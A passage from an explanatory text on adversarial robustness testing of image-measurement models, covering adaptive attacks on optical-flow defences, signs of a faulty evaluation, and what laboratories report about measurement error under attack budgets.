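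An adaptive test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attacker computes gradients through every added step, or through a smooth substitute where a step has no useful gradient, and averages over any randomness in the defence. The attack must also fool any detector. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two methods that find and remove patches before the software estimates optical flow. Against attacks that accounted for the removal, both methods made every flow network except FlowNetC less robust than with no defence. They also reduced accuracy on clean scenes.

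Some results are signs of a faulty test. A many-step attack shouldn't do less damage than a single-step attack, and a black-box attack shouldn't do more damage than one that uses the model's weights. Damage should also keep growing with the perturbation budget until the model fails.

### What a laboratory should report

A laboratory that publishes a quantitative model should report the model's error in the measurement's own unit at several attack budgets, such as a quarter, one and four grey levels. For each budget, it should list the average signed error, the spread across images and the worst cases, because an average can hide a failure on one type of specimen. The 2024 segmentation study found that the networks with the highest pixel accuracy under attack seemed to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. In a microscope image, the small objects may be the cells the laboratory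 wants to count.

The same table should include the effect of random noise of equal size and the instrument's repeatability. For the linear thickness model, an attack of 0.31 grey levels shifts the measurement by about 8 µm, which is the repeatability limit. The attack size needed to reach that limit would make it easy to compare two models that measure the same thing on the same images.

The laboratory should also test a classical method on the same images, using an attack designed for that method. If the software follows the strongest edge, the attack requires a search that doesn't depend on gradients.
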